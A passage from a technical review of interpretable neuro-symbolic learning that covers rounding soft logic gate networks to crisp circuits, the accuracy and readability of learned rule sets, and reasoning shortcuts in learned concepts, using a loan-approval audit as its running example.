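| stable_income | guarantor | Soft unit | Rounded unit ("A") | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

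The soft unit behaves most like OR but rounds to "A". The gates "B" and OR both output true for an applicant who has only a guarantor. Together they have 60% of the weight, so the soft system approves her with a cut-off of 0.5. But "A" has more weight than either gate alone, so the printed rule is "approve IF stable_income", which she fails.

### What rounding costs, and why

The discretization gap is the difference in performance between a soft system and the crisp system rounded from it. In 2022, Petersen and colleagues found a gap of less than 0.1 percentage points on MNIST, which they attributed to most units settling on one gate during training. Harder tasks and deeper networks have larger gaps. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original design lost about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and that the gap grew with the number of layers. In the translation experiment,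 the share of words the network predicted correctly fell from 30.9% to 27.7% after rounding.

Yousefi and colleagues also checked how many units had settled on a gate. In their 12-layer network, 49.81% had weights spread about as evenly as those of an untrained unit. Rounding still assigns each of these units a gate, so a reader of the finished circuit could not tell which gates training had chosen and which were close to arbitrary.

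The crisp system's output can differ from the soft system's. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, reports that Youngsung Kim divides this gap into two parts. The selection gap comes from replacing each mixture with one gate, and the computation gap comes from then evaluating that gate on true and false instead of on values in between. Suppose an applicant has 0.4 for stable_income and 0.8 for guarantor, and the mixture of "A", "B" and OR gives her 0.66. Selecting "A" lowers this to 0.4, and rounding her stable_income value then lowers it to 0.

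If the network's original inputs are all true or false, there is no computation gap, because crisp gates then produce only 0s and 1s in every layer. The image networks meet this condition because they convert pixels to 0s and 1s before the first gate. In other systems, inputs can fall between 0 and 1, as when a lender's neural network outputs 0.4 for stable_income. The translation network represents words by such values during training and rounds them afterwards. Bührer and colleagues added a penalty that pushed these values towards 0 or 1, but rounding still lowered the score.

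Gerlach adds that relaxation can itself cause problems, because the best soft system may not resemble any crisp one. The losses in the example below are invented.

| System | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best possible crisp system | 0.30 |
| Best possible soft system | 0.28 |
| Soft system that training found | 0.33 |
| Crisp system rounded from it | 0.36 |

The discretization gap here is 0.03, the difference between the last two rows. The system the lender deploys is 0.06 worse than the best crisp system. Imperfect training adds 0.05 to that difference, rounding adds 0.03, and relaxation subtracts 0.02. Relaxation helps because soft systems include every crisp one and can sometimes do better. A lender could therefore eliminate the discretization gap and still deploy poor rules.

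Gerlach proves that rounding only when every unit has nearly all its weight on one gate does not, in general, keep the added error small. Suppose 64% of applicants repay and nothing distinguishes them from the others, so the best score to give everyone, under squared error, is 0.64. The system has 100 units, each with a weight of 0.01 on the constant "true" and 0.99 on the constant "false", and its score is 0.64 times the sum of their outputs. The outputs add up to 1, so the score is 0.64. Rounding turns every unit to "false", which lowers the score to 0 and raises the average squared error by 0.64², or about 0.41. With a million units, each could have 99.9999% of its weight on "false" and the error would rise by the same amount. A crisp system with exactly one unit set to "true" would still give everyone the best score.

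The construction is artificial because it relies on constant gates, which Petersen and colleagues found to be rare in a trained network. In Gerlach's trained networks, rounding one unit typically changed its output by less than 0.002. But the proof shows why reporting that "all gates are at least 99% certain" can't replace testing the rounded system.

### Making definite choices during training

Yousefi and colleagues reduced the gap by making each unit use a single gate during training. On each pass through the network, they add a separate random number to each gate's score and use only the gate with the highest total in each unit. The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, which makes each gate's chance of being chosen equal to its selection weight. The unit with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would act as "A" on 40% of passes, "B" on 30% and OR on 30%.

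For an applicant with only a guarantor, the soft unit always gives 0.6. The noisy unit gives 0 on 40% of passes and 1 on the rest. If OR is the right gate, the loss now includes the full error from each pass on which the unit acts as "A", which pushes training away from that gate more strongly. A definite choice has no derivative, so the method uses the derivative of the noisy mixture instead, a substitution called a straight-through estimator.

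On CIFAR-10, the method cut the gap by 98%, reached the original network's best accuracy about 4.5 times faster, and left no units undecided. The gap also stayed small as the network got deeper. Using the noise with mixtures narrowed the gap too, but by less than using it with definite choices. Definite choices led to slightly slower learning than mixtures did.

The temperature, which controls how evenly the borrowed derivative spreads over the gates, also affected accuracy and training speed. Accuracy peaked at 57.8% with a temperature of 1 and at 57.3% with a temperature of 0.25, but the lower temperature got close to its peak in fewer than half as many steps. With a temperature of 2, accuracy reached only 49.0%.

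Yousefi and colleagues argue that the noise steers training towards solutions where small changes to the scores barely affect the loss, so that rounding does less harm. Their proof uses an approximation that becomes more accurate as the temperature rises. At a temperature of 0.25, the terms it ignores could be larger than the one it keeps, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof.

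*Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) describes a variant with two temperatures. A low temperature makes the choice of gate nearly definite when the network computes an answer, and a high one spreads the gradient widely during training. The resulting networks used the 16 gates more evenly than those from competing methods, which suggests that training explored more of the options. This evenness doesn't show how closely the soft and crisp networks agree.

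### Annealing the mixture

A designer can also sharpen the mixture gradually by lowering the softmax temperature, which is called annealing. The softmax divides every score by the temperature, so a lower temperature moves weight towards the leading gate. If the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.1 changes them to about 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. When the temperature is close to zero, rounding changes almost nothing.

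In this example, though, the leading gate is the wrong one. The soft value for the applicant with only a guarantor falls from 0.6 to 0.1, so annealing would close the gap by making the soft system as bad as the crisp one. Continuing to train while the temperature falls can prevent this. The loss for such applicants rises, and gradient descent can then raise the score of OR, unless the temperature is already so low that OR gets almost no gradient.

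Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, used annealing to learn the wiring. Each gate input starts as a weighted mixture of many possible connections, and the temperature falls until only one is left. They used straight-through choices to select each gate's function and removed the two constant functions from the options. A network with two layers of 8,000 gates reached 98.92% accuracy on MNIST. A network with one such layer reached 98.45%, about the same as the 2022 network, which had 384,000 randomly wired gates.

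### Four numbers instead of sixteen

Rüttgers and colleagues changed what the unit trains. Instead of 16 weights, it has four numbers between 0 and 1, one for each row of its truth table. If the inputs are p and q, the output is

(1 − p)(1 − q)w₀₀ + (1 − p)q w₀₁ + p(1 − q)w₁₀ + pq w₁₁

The unit that behaved like OR now has the values 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. Rounding each at 0.5 gives 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is OR. Rounding selects the gate closest to the soft unit's outputs for true-or-false inputs, so the split-vote problem cannot occur. The gate's outputs can still differ from the soft unit's, as they do here when 0.6 becomes 1.

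The change also cuts the model's memory use to a quarter, lets it train in up to 8.5 times fewer steps, and makes computing gradients up to 1.86 times faster. The reduction in size is larger for gates with more inputs. A six-input gate needs 64 numbers, whereas a separate weight for every possible six-input gate would take about 18 quintillion.

The 16-weight version also weakens the gradient, because every gate has an opposite, such as AND and NOT AND, and their derivatives cancel when the two have similar weights. The four-number version avoids this cancellation. Across 40 layers, the gradient shrank to about 10⁻³⁴ in the 16-weight version. It still shrank to 10⁻¹⁶ in the four-number version with an ordinary random start, so Rüttgers and colleagues kept the 2024 practice of starting every unit close to "A". On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, accuracy was as good as before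 and sometimes better.

### Rounding before training ends

*Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) presents a method that rounds one layer after another during training, so later layers can adapt to the true-or-false outputs they will receive in the finished circuit.

Gerlach's method, TaskFreeze, uses the predicted effect on the loss to decide when to round each unit. It calculates this effect by multiplying the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's output by the change that rounding would make to that output. For example, suppose a unit outputs 0.6, rounding would change this to 0, and the derivative is −0.5. The loss is predicted to rise by −0.5 × −0.6 = 0.3, so the unit should stay soft for now. TaskFreeze fixes a unit at its leading gate only after the predicted effect has stayed favourable for several checks.

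The rank correlation between these predictions and the measured effects ranged from 0.58 to 0.99 depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.45 for entropy. This is a reason to distrust limits like ANDRE's, which use entropy to decide what to print. However, the predictions were reliable only for small changes. When Gerlach used them to pick a new gate from all 16, this selected for gates that would change the output a great deal, and the loss often rose.

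The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after rounding, for two sizes of one design and a small version of another. The simplest alternative to TaskFreeze rounds all units at once at a preset point in training and then continues.

| Method | Compact, small (%) | Compact, medium (%) | Tree design, small (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round after training | 64.63 | 67.67 | 59.29 |
| Round each unit when its entropy settles | 64.11 | 68.47 | 59.97 |
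| Round all units at once, then continue | 66.41 | 69.26 | 60.50 |
| TaskFreeze | 66.25 | 69.34 | 60.76 |

Rounding everything at once before training ended gained 1.2 to 1.8 points over rounding at the end, and TaskFreeze did no better, given the variation between runs. Training against crisp gates seems to matter more than the order in which units become crisp. These gains are not directly comparable with the 98% reduction from Gumbel noise, because they measure how good the final circuit is, while Yousefi and colleagues measured how closely the circuit matches its soft version.

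### Whole-number weights

Neurons in Łukasiewicz networks are exact ANDs and ORs when their weights are 1 or −1 and their bias is suitable. These networks need a different kind of rounding, called crystallization, which drives the weights to whole numbers. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* measures progress by summing the squared distances from each weight to the nearest whole number, and treats a network as crystallized when that sum is below 0.001.

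The paper compares three ways to crystallize a network, or bring its weights to whole numbers, on six standard data sets. A straight-through estimator, which computes answers with rounded weights but adjusts unrounded copies, crystallized every network and had the best overall accuracy. Levenberg–Marquardt, an older method that uses information about curvature, found exact formulas within a few steps on simple logical puzzles but sometimes failed to reach whole numbers. A penalty on fractional weights crystallized networks consistently but performed badly on data with many relevant features.

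All three can use a function that pushes weights towards whole numbers late in training. For a weight w between 0 and 1, the function is cosⁿ((1 − w)π/2), where n rises from 2 to 16. At n = 2, it moves 0.7 up to 0.79 and 0.3 down to 0.21, as intended. As n grows, however, the formula sends every weight below 1 towards 0, although the paper states that it approaches ordinary rounding. At n = 16, it turns 0.7 into 0.16. A weight of 0.7 that passes once through n = 2, 4, 8 and 16 ends at 0.14 and then rounds to 0, which deletes the atom from the rule. The schedule is safe only if the early settings have already brought the weights very close to whole numbers.

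Whole-number weights also don't guarantee a simple formula. Suppose a neuron sums stable_income, guarantor and deposit with a weight of 1 each, adds a bias of −1, and limits the total to between 0 and 1. With true-or-false inputs, it approves anyone who has at least two of the three, which is neither an AND nor an OR of them. The extraction method then tries to split the neuron into two smaller ones. One result is "stable_income AND (guarantor OR deposit)", which wrongly refuses an applicant with a guarantor and a deposit but no stable income.

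The paper scores such approximations by λ = e^(−average error), so a perfect match scores 1. This one is wrong in one case out of eight and scores 0.88. If the lender prints the approximation but keeps running the original neuron, the printed rule is not the one it uses. Replacing the neuron with the approximation makes the printed rule accurate, but some applicants then get a different decision than the neuron would have given.

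The network produced a short formula that is 97.2% accurate on MONK-3, a puzzle about the features of imaginary robots. The paper says this formula captures the true rule, but Petersen and colleagues list a decision-tree program that scores 100% on the same puzzle, so the formula probably leaves out part of the rule.

### When the printed rule decides the case

A lender that rounds its network, tests the result and deploys the crisp version can give an auditor the exact circuit that decides applications, so fidelity is perfect by construction. Bad rounding makes the decisions worse, but it does not mislead the auditor about how the system makes them. The same is true of a crystallized Łukasiewicz network whose neurons are all exact connectives. It can keep truth values such as 0.4, as long as the reader knows which versions of AND and OR the formula uses.

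If a lender instead keeps the soft system running and shows people rounded rules, every rounding error becomes an error in the explanation. *NEUROSYMB-MRG* (Fu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this general kind for writing reports on medical scans. Its nodes combine two findings as α × AND + (1 − α) × OR, with a trainable α. For interpretability, the system also keeps true-or-false copies of the findings and uses a hard selection when it writes out rules. If α is 0.6, and one finding is definitely present and the other definitely absent, the node outputs 0.4. A doctor would expect 0 after reading the node as AND, or 1 after reading it as OR.

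A small discretization gap does not show that the rounded rules make the same decisions as the soft system, which is what an auditor needs to know, because the gap compares only overall performance. Suppose the soft system and the rounded rules each judge 900 of 1,000 past applicants correctly. The gap is zero, but if they share no mistakes, they disagree about 200 people, and for each of those people the rules give a reason for a decision the system did not make. A lender that describes a soft system with crisp rules should therefore report how often the two agree on the same applicants and list the cases where they differ.

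Soft systems with unweighted Gödel operators pass that test automatically, apart from exact ties. For product logic, weighted rules and mixtures of gates, agreement has to be measured after each round of training. Deploying the crisp system makes this check unnecessary, though rounding may reduce accuracy. It does not make the rule any shorter. The convolutional network's 61 million gates describe exactly how it classifies a photograph, but there are too many for anyone to read.

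## What makes a learned rule readable

A circuit of 61 million gates fails the second premise of the audit argument, that a person can follow the rule. Yet it consists entirely of logic, and people often call a system readable for that reason alone. The word "readable" can refer to any of four properties:

- The rule uses logical notation.
- The rule is short.
- The reader knows what its atoms describe.
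- The reader can use the rule to predict the system's decisions.

A rule can have some of these properties without the others. The circuit has only the logical notation. The program that ∂ILP learned for Fizz is also short, but a reader has to work out what its predicates pred1 and pred2 mean. A credit score that adds 20 points for a stable income and subtracts 30 for a recent default uses no logical notation, yet an applicant can add up her points and see whether she passes.

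An auditor mainly needs to predict the system's decisions. Logical notation, brevity and familiar atoms matter to her only if they help her do that, and measuring how much they help requires experiments with people.

### Experiments with readers

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, proposed a way to measure how well people understand a logic program. Participants study the program briefly and then use it from memory to classify new cases. Their average accuracy is the program's comprehensibility for that group.

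One experiment compared programs with and without invented predicates. Comprehension depended on the program's complexity and on whether it contained predicates with meaningless names. A learned rule can also teach people something they would not have found themselves. In another experiment, participants could not work out a relational concept from examples alone, but they applied it correctly after reading the definition Metagol had learned.

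Explanations taken from a machine-learned strategy can make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) asked people to learn a simple two-player game, in some cases with such explanations. Some explanations improved their play, but others left them playing significantly worse than people who had learned without help. The researchers proposed that an explanation helps only if the strategy is simple enough to learn and following it takes less mental effort than solving the problem without it.

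Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, measured which features of a rule set slow readers down. They showed online participants IF-THEN rules about made-up situations, such as choosing medicine for aliens, and asked them to predict the rules' output, check a proposed output, or say whether changing one fact would change the output. New intermediate concepts slowed readers most, longer rule sets also slowed them, and repeated terms had little effect. Accuracy varied much less than speed, but participants found the questions about changed facts especially hard. An auditor must answer such questions when a refused applicant asks what she could have done differently.

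These findings count against the way ∂ILP keeps its rules short, which is to move extra conditions into invented predicates such as pred1.

All three studies used small, artificial tasks, so they are weak evidence of how a professional auditor would cope with a real lending system. Stan and colleagues found that such studies are rare and that designers usually count rules and conditions instead.

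### Lists, counts and points

A reader also has to know how a system combines its rules. Xu, Walter and Vreeken, in *Neural Rule Lists*, describe NeuRules, which learns an ordered list and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. Its list for predicting heart disease begins like this:

- If the patient has no chest pain, no chest pain during exercise, and an ST depression (a measurement from a heart trace) between 0.88 and 5.24, predict yes.
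- Otherwise, if the patient has no chest pain, is between 45.5 and 66.4 years old, and is female, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if resting blood pressure is below 151, ST depression is below 2.65, and "Thal" is normal, predict no.

Suppose a patient has neither kind of pain, an ST depression of 1.5, a blood pressure of 140 and a normal Thal result. She meets the conditions for "no", but she also meets the conditions at the top of the list, so the system predicts "yes". A reader who looks at one rule in isolation can get the answer wrong. To use the tenth rule, the reader has to check that the nine above it don't apply. But the first rule that applies settles the case, so the reader can stop there.

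Other systems let every rule contribute. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (Yue and Jha, 2024) adapts logic gate networks to tables of data. Its differentiable logic network (DLN) learns the gates, the wiring between them, and the thresholds that turn numbers into true or false. Like the original gate networks, it predicts the class with the most true outputs.

Suh and Jha (2026) trace one such decision in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*. A DLN classified a patient as having hepatitis C by a count of 8 to 7. They explain the result by the patient's enzyme levels: ALP was above 40.62, AST was at most 55.09 and GGT was below a similar limit. But the network tests ALP twice, at 40.16 and 40.62, and AST twice, at 55.70 and 55.09. The explanation also leaves out everything that contributed to the 7 for "healthy". Because the margin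 is one, the reader needs both sides to work out which change would reverse the result.

Even so, a doctor can question this explanation. Doctors usually treat a raised AST level as a sign of liver damage, so she might ask why the network counts a lower level as evidence of disease.

A third design adds up points. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) introduces FLARE, which gives each rule a positive or negative number of points for each class. The system multiplies the points by the rule's truth value and adds the results to a starting value. Most rules have one condition, and the rest have two or three. The table shows how FLARE predicts a low income for a 27-year-old woman with a master's degree who works 40 hours a week. A total above zero means that FLARE predicts an income of at most $50,000.

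| Rule | Points | Truth value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −1.13 |
| Relationship is "not in family" | 1.79 | 1.00 | 1.79 |
| Age is "young" | 1.13 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| Age is "young" or lower, never married, and hours are "fairly high" or lower | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Education is "postgraduate" | −0.73 | 1.00 | −0.73 |
| Sex is "female" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Hours are "low" or lower | 1.16 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
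| 29 other rules, each at most 0.10 true | | | about 0.5 |
| Total | | | 2.85 |

An auditor can see at once that being female pushes the prediction towards a low income, which would be a serious finding in a lending system. But to calculate the total by hand, the auditor would have to evaluate 35 rules, several of which use the person's age.

### The claim that accuracy costs readability

Suh and Jha write that models designed to be interpretable often lose some accuracy. This is plausible because several features that can make a system more accurate also give a reader more to follow. More candidate rules let the system make finer distinctions, more weights let it combine many weak clues, and extra layers let it build conditions out of other conditions. It can also represent each concept by an embedding, a list of numbers that holds more information than the concept's name.

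In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) called it a myth that models must trade accuracy for readability. She argued that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on well-prepared tables with meaningful columns. She also argued that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable.

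One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. A short list of rules about age and criminal record could match its accuracy. Later results on COMPAS data are consistent with her claim. In Yue and Jha's tests, all eight methods scored between 62.5% and 68.1%, with the DLN at 67.6% and an ordinary neural network at 66.6%. In the NeuRules tests, three methods that learn short rule lists tied for the best score.

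### Where short rules are enough

*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer test because it reports the size of the learned rules alongside their accuracy. A Neural Logic Network is an OR of ANDs. During training, each weight in an AND lies between −1 and 1. Its size is the probability that the rule requires an atom, or the atom's negation if the weight is negative. Weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy" are hard to read. After training, the method rounds the weights one at a time according to their effect on the loss. It might turn these into 1, −1 and 0, which mean "a ball that is not green". It then removes atoms that the network doesn't need.

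The table compares NLN with three other methods. The Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL) learns rules and combines them in a weighted sum. The decision diagrams generalise decision trees. XGBoost, the unreadable benchmark, adds up the outputs of many trees. F1 combines the share of true cases a system finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, and a perfect score is 100.

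| Data set | NLN: rules | NLN: F1 | RRL: rules | RRL: F1 | Diagram: rules | Diagram: F1 | XGBoost: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 8.0 | 100 | 313.6 | 100 | 29.8 | 83.9 | 99.9 |
| Chess endgame | 9.2 | 99.3 | 461.8 | 99.5 | 18.8 | 97.9 | 99.3 |
| Kidney disease | 6.8 | 98.1 | 35.0 | 98.9 | 3.0 | 97.7 | 99.0 |
| Wine | 29.4 | 94.4 | 38.6 | 95.6 | 4.2 | 95.9 | 98.2 |
| Adult (income) | 69.2 | 65.4 | 2,855.2 | 80.3 | 5.6 | 60.5 | 70.5 |
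| Balance scale | 71.8 | 53.8 | 169.2 | 78.8 | 22.6 | 53.3 | 66.9 |

For tic-tac-toe, NLN found exactly the eight winning lines. RRL also classified every board correctly but used about 314 rules, so the extra rules did not improve accuracy. On the chess and kidney data, NLN used fewer than ten rules and came within one point of XGBoost. These results support Rudin's argument that interpretable models can be about as accurate as black-box models.

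In the balance-scale task, the system receives the weight on each side and its distance from the centre, and has to predict which side goes down. NLN scores 25 points below RRL. The correct rule is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results, but as Perreault and colleagues note, an NLN can express this only by listing all 625 possible cases. A person who reads the arithmetic rule can predict every outcome, while the 72 logical rules are harder to follow and less accurate. The accuracy is lost by insisting on IF-THEN rules, and a readable model in another form would avoid the loss.

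The comparison on the income data is doubtful, although readability appears to lower scores most there. RRL scores ten points above XGBoost, which is surprising on such a well-studied data set. This may be because RRL's score averages F1 over both income groups, while the other scores cover only high earners. In the NeuRules tests, where each method could use ten rules, RRL scored 0.77 on this data set and NeuRules 0.80.

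Rule counts can also be misleading. NLN's 69 income rules contain about 22.5 conditions each, or more than 1,500 in all. The decision diagram has about 14 conditions and scores only five points lower. Perreault and colleagues point out that an NLN rule can accept several values for a column. A rule that accepts any of four values for each of two columns replaces 16 plain ANDs.

The neural DNF of Cingillioglu and Russo (2021) also learns an OR of ANDs. Its inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and an AND neuron outputs a positive number for "true". The neuron computes the weighted sum of its inputs, adds the largest absolute weight, and subtracts the sum of the absolute weights. When every condition holds, the result equals the largest absolute weight. Each failed condition lowers the result by twice that condition's absolute weight. With weights of 3 and 1, the neuron still outputs 3 −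 2 = 1 when only the second condition fails, so it is not yet an AND. Giving all the remaining weights the same size fixes this, and a person can read the rule from the atoms alone only after that step.

Even a short rule that is accurate on the data it was learned from may be false. NLN learned four rules from data on 400 patients that classify every patient correctly. One of them is "IF diabetes THEN chronic kidney disease", although many people with diabetes have healthy kidneys. A doctor can spot this problem because she can read the rule. Perreault and colleagues warn against treating these rules as exact, and suggest that experts use them as ideas for further research.

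Another run on tic-tac-toe produced a different perfect model. It found the winning rows and columns, but instead of the winning diagonals it learned that X wins if a diagonal contains no O. Rudin's argument relies on the existence of many equally good models. The drawback for an auditor is that two lenders with the same data and the same accuracy could show her different rules.

### What trees and weighted rules achieve

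Yue and Jha compared DLNs with seven other methods on 20 data sets, using balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal importance. DLNs had the best average rank, 2.3, compared with 4.0 for random forests and 4.2 for ordinary neural networks. The DLNs beat single decision trees on every data set, but the trees were much smaller.

| Data set | Tree (%) | Random forest (%) | Neural network (%) | DLN (%) | Stored numbers, tree | Stored numbers, DLN |
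|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers leaving | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.9 | 75.8 | 13 | 129 |
| COMPAS | 63.7 | 64.9 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 8 | 136 |
| Diabetes | 85.6 | 86.1 | 78.7 | 88.0 | 6 | 99 |
| Hepatitis C | 90.7 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 21 | 127 |
| Letter | 39.7 | 33.6 | 94.7 | 69.1 | 101 | about 1,300 |

On the COMPAS data, the DLN scored four points higher than the tree but stored 17 times as many numbers, so a reader might reasonably prefer the tree. On the hepatitis C data, random forests and AdaBoost, an older boosting method, both beat the DLN. The DLN and the trees all did poorly on Letter, where the task is to identify which of 26 letters a set of shape measurements comes from.

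The low score for random forests on Letter is a reason to doubt the comparison. Forests usually classify more than 90% of these letters correctly, so the ones in this test were probably much too small. Yue and Jha also left out gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost, which are often the strongest methods on tabular data. They offer diagrams of trained networks as evidence that DLNs are interpretable, but report no test with readers.

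Yue and Jha (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression*, extended DLNs to predict quantities. The output is a weighted sum of rules. Across 15 data sets, random forests explained 81.5% of the variation on average, DLNs 81.0%, neural networks 80.8% and single trees 77.7%. A single tree did better than the DLN on three of the data sets, including one about Parkinson's disease, where the tree explained 92.0% of the variation and the DLN 85.9%.

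Suh and Jha tried to make DLNs more accurate by training them to match the output probabilities of an ordinary neural network. One version raised accuracy on diabetes data from 84.3% to 86.1% and halved the number of operations in the network, so greater accuracy doesn't always require a larger network. Another version raised accuracy on COMPAS from 66.3% to 68.4% but nearly doubled the number of gate operations. The largest gain, from 59.4% to 74.9% on liver disease data, may be partly luck, because DLNs without this training averaged 66.5% on the same task in the 2024 tests.

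NeuRules also shows that shorter rules can be more accurate. It gives each condition in a rule a weight, and a weight of zero removes the condition. In the simplest version, a condition that fails brings the whole rule to zero and blocks the gradient that could lower its weight, so useless conditions stay in the rule. Xu and colleagues added a small constant that keeps this gradient from becoming zero. The rules became shorter, and average F1 rose by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

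With a limit of ten rules, NeuRules averaged 0.79 over 22 data sets. RL-Net, another neural rule-list learner, came second with 0.77. Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists, a 2017 method that does not use gradients, beat NeuRules on several large data sets, including the income data. The main comparison includes only rule learners, so it does not show how much accuracy someone gives up by using ten rules instead of a boosted model.

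Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared FLARE with tuned gradient-boosted trees on 42 data sets. FLARE scored 1.00 to 1.11 F1 points below the boosted trees, about the same as random forests, and 7.69 to 12.38 points above the other rule learners. Part of its accuracy comes from averaging several models, which can multiply the number of rules by the number of models.

Another experiment tested which part of a rule learner matters most by generating rules at random, fixing them, and training only the weights. This system was more accurate than every published differentiable rule learner in the comparison. Each random rule can be as short and familiar as a learned one, but because its conditions were chosen at random, readers learn little about the data from it and have to look at the weights instead. For tables without a simple underlying rule, weighted sums therefore improve accuracy, but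 they make the system's output hard to work out mentally, even though a person can still inspect each rule.

### A different rule for each applicant

The Deep Concept Reasoner, by Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), avoids a long list of rules by writing a new rule for every input. It represents each concept by a truth value and an embedding. Neural networks use the embeddings to select which concepts appear in the rule and which of those are preceded by NOT. The system then applies the rule to the truth values. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* reports improvements of up to 25% over earlier interpretable models that use concepts.

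Suppose two applicants both have a stable income and a recent default. For one, the system generates the rule "approve IF stable_income AND NOT recent_default" and refuses the loan. For the other, it treats the default as irrelevant, generates "approve IF stable_income", and approves the loan. Both rules are short, use familiar atoms, and are the rules that produced the decisions. Yet an auditor who has read both can't predict the decision for a third applicant with the same income and credit history, because the reason for the different treatment lies in the networks that generated the rules, which she can't read.

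The refused applicant can't rely on her rule either. It implies that she would have got the loan without the default, but a different credit history could change the embeddings, and the system might then produce a different rule. An auditor could collect the rules from 10,000 past decisions and look for patterns, but the next applicant might get a rule that isn't in the collection.

One alternative is to recognise the concepts with a neural network and then apply the same rules to everyone. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested FLARE in this role on image data, and it was the best rule-based option in five of six settings. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise in which the system learns a fixed set of rules and a neural network selects one for each input. An auditor can read every rule in advance and check, for example,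 that none of them approves an applicant with a recent default, but she can't tell which rule the network will select for a particular applicant.

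## Whether the symbols still mean what their names say

An auditor who has read all the rules still has to trust the names in them. In the loan rule, she assumes that recent_default is true of people who recently defaulted. But if a neural network computes that atom, and the lender trains the network with only the correct loan decisions as labels, the network may learn something else.

Suppose one network reads an applicant's bank statements and outputs stable_income and recent_default. It could learn to set stable_income to true for everyone without a recent default, and recent_default to true for everyone with an unstable income.

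| True situation | Network's stable_income | Network's recent_default | Decision under the rule | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable income, no default | 1 | 0 | approve | approve |
| Stable income, default | 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse |
| Unstable income, no default | 1 | 1 | refuse | refuse |
| Unstable income, default | 0 | 1 | refuse | refuse |

Every decision is right, so training has nothing to correct. But the lender would tell an applicant with an unstable income and a clean credit record that it refused her because of a recent default.

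*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of computing concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. Its example is a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. If the car's network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops when it should. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when pedestrians are in the road.

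Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the problem, that a shortcut does no harm if the user needs only correct decisions on cases like those in training. An auditor also needs the symbols to mean what their names say, because even a formal proof that the system never approves anyone with a recent default would apply only to whatever the network labels "recent default".

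### Counting the readings that fit the labels

We can count the shortcuts in a smaller case. A network takes two handwritten binary digits as input, and its only training label is whether they differ. It maps each of the four true pairs (00, 01, 10 and 11) to one of the same four pairs. We call each complete mapping a reading, and there are 4⁴ = 256 possible readings.

The label is "same" for 00 and 11 and "different" for 01 and 10. A reading fits every label if it reports each pair as itself or as the other pair with the same label. That gives two options for each of the four pairs, so 2⁴ = 16 readings fit, and 15 of them are unintended. One of the 15 swaps 0 and 1 everywhere. Another reports 00 for both "same" pairs and 01 for both "different" pairs.

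In general, if M combinations of concepts lead to the same label, they multiply the number of readings that fit by M^M. For the loan rule, one combination leads to approval and three to refusal, so 1¹ × 3³ = 27 readings fit, 26 of them unintended. For the "move forward" and "stop" decisions in the driving task BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues calculate 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰, a number with almost 700 digits.

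The count is much lower if the network has to read each digit separately, because only its outputs for a 0 and for a 1 can vary. If it reports the same digit for both, every pair looks alike and the labels can't be matched. Only the correct reading and the one that swaps 0 and 1 fit the labels. In van Krieken and colleagues' experiment, 11 of 20 networks learned the swap.

Extra information can rule out more readings. The designer might supply the correct digits for some pairs, or add a second label such as "both digits are 1". The designer could also add a reconstruction loss, which requires a second network to redraw the images from the predicted digits, so the system can't label two different digit pairs as the same pair.

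| What training uses | Fitting readings, digits read together | Fitting readings, digits read separately |
|---|---|---|
| Label "same" or "different" only | 16 | 2 |
| The same, plus a reconstruction loss | 4 | 2 |
| The same, plus the correct digits for 00 and 01 | 4 | 1 |
| The same, plus both of these additions | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus the label "both digits are 1" | 4 | 1 |

### When the intended reading is the only one

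The overview by Marconato and colleagues gives conditions under which a system that fits the labels perfectly must have the right concepts:

- Each input contains enough information to determine its true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the label under the rules.
- No other definite reading that the network can learn fits every combination of concepts in the training data.
- Hedging between two combinations with different labels always makes the system less than fully confident in its answer.

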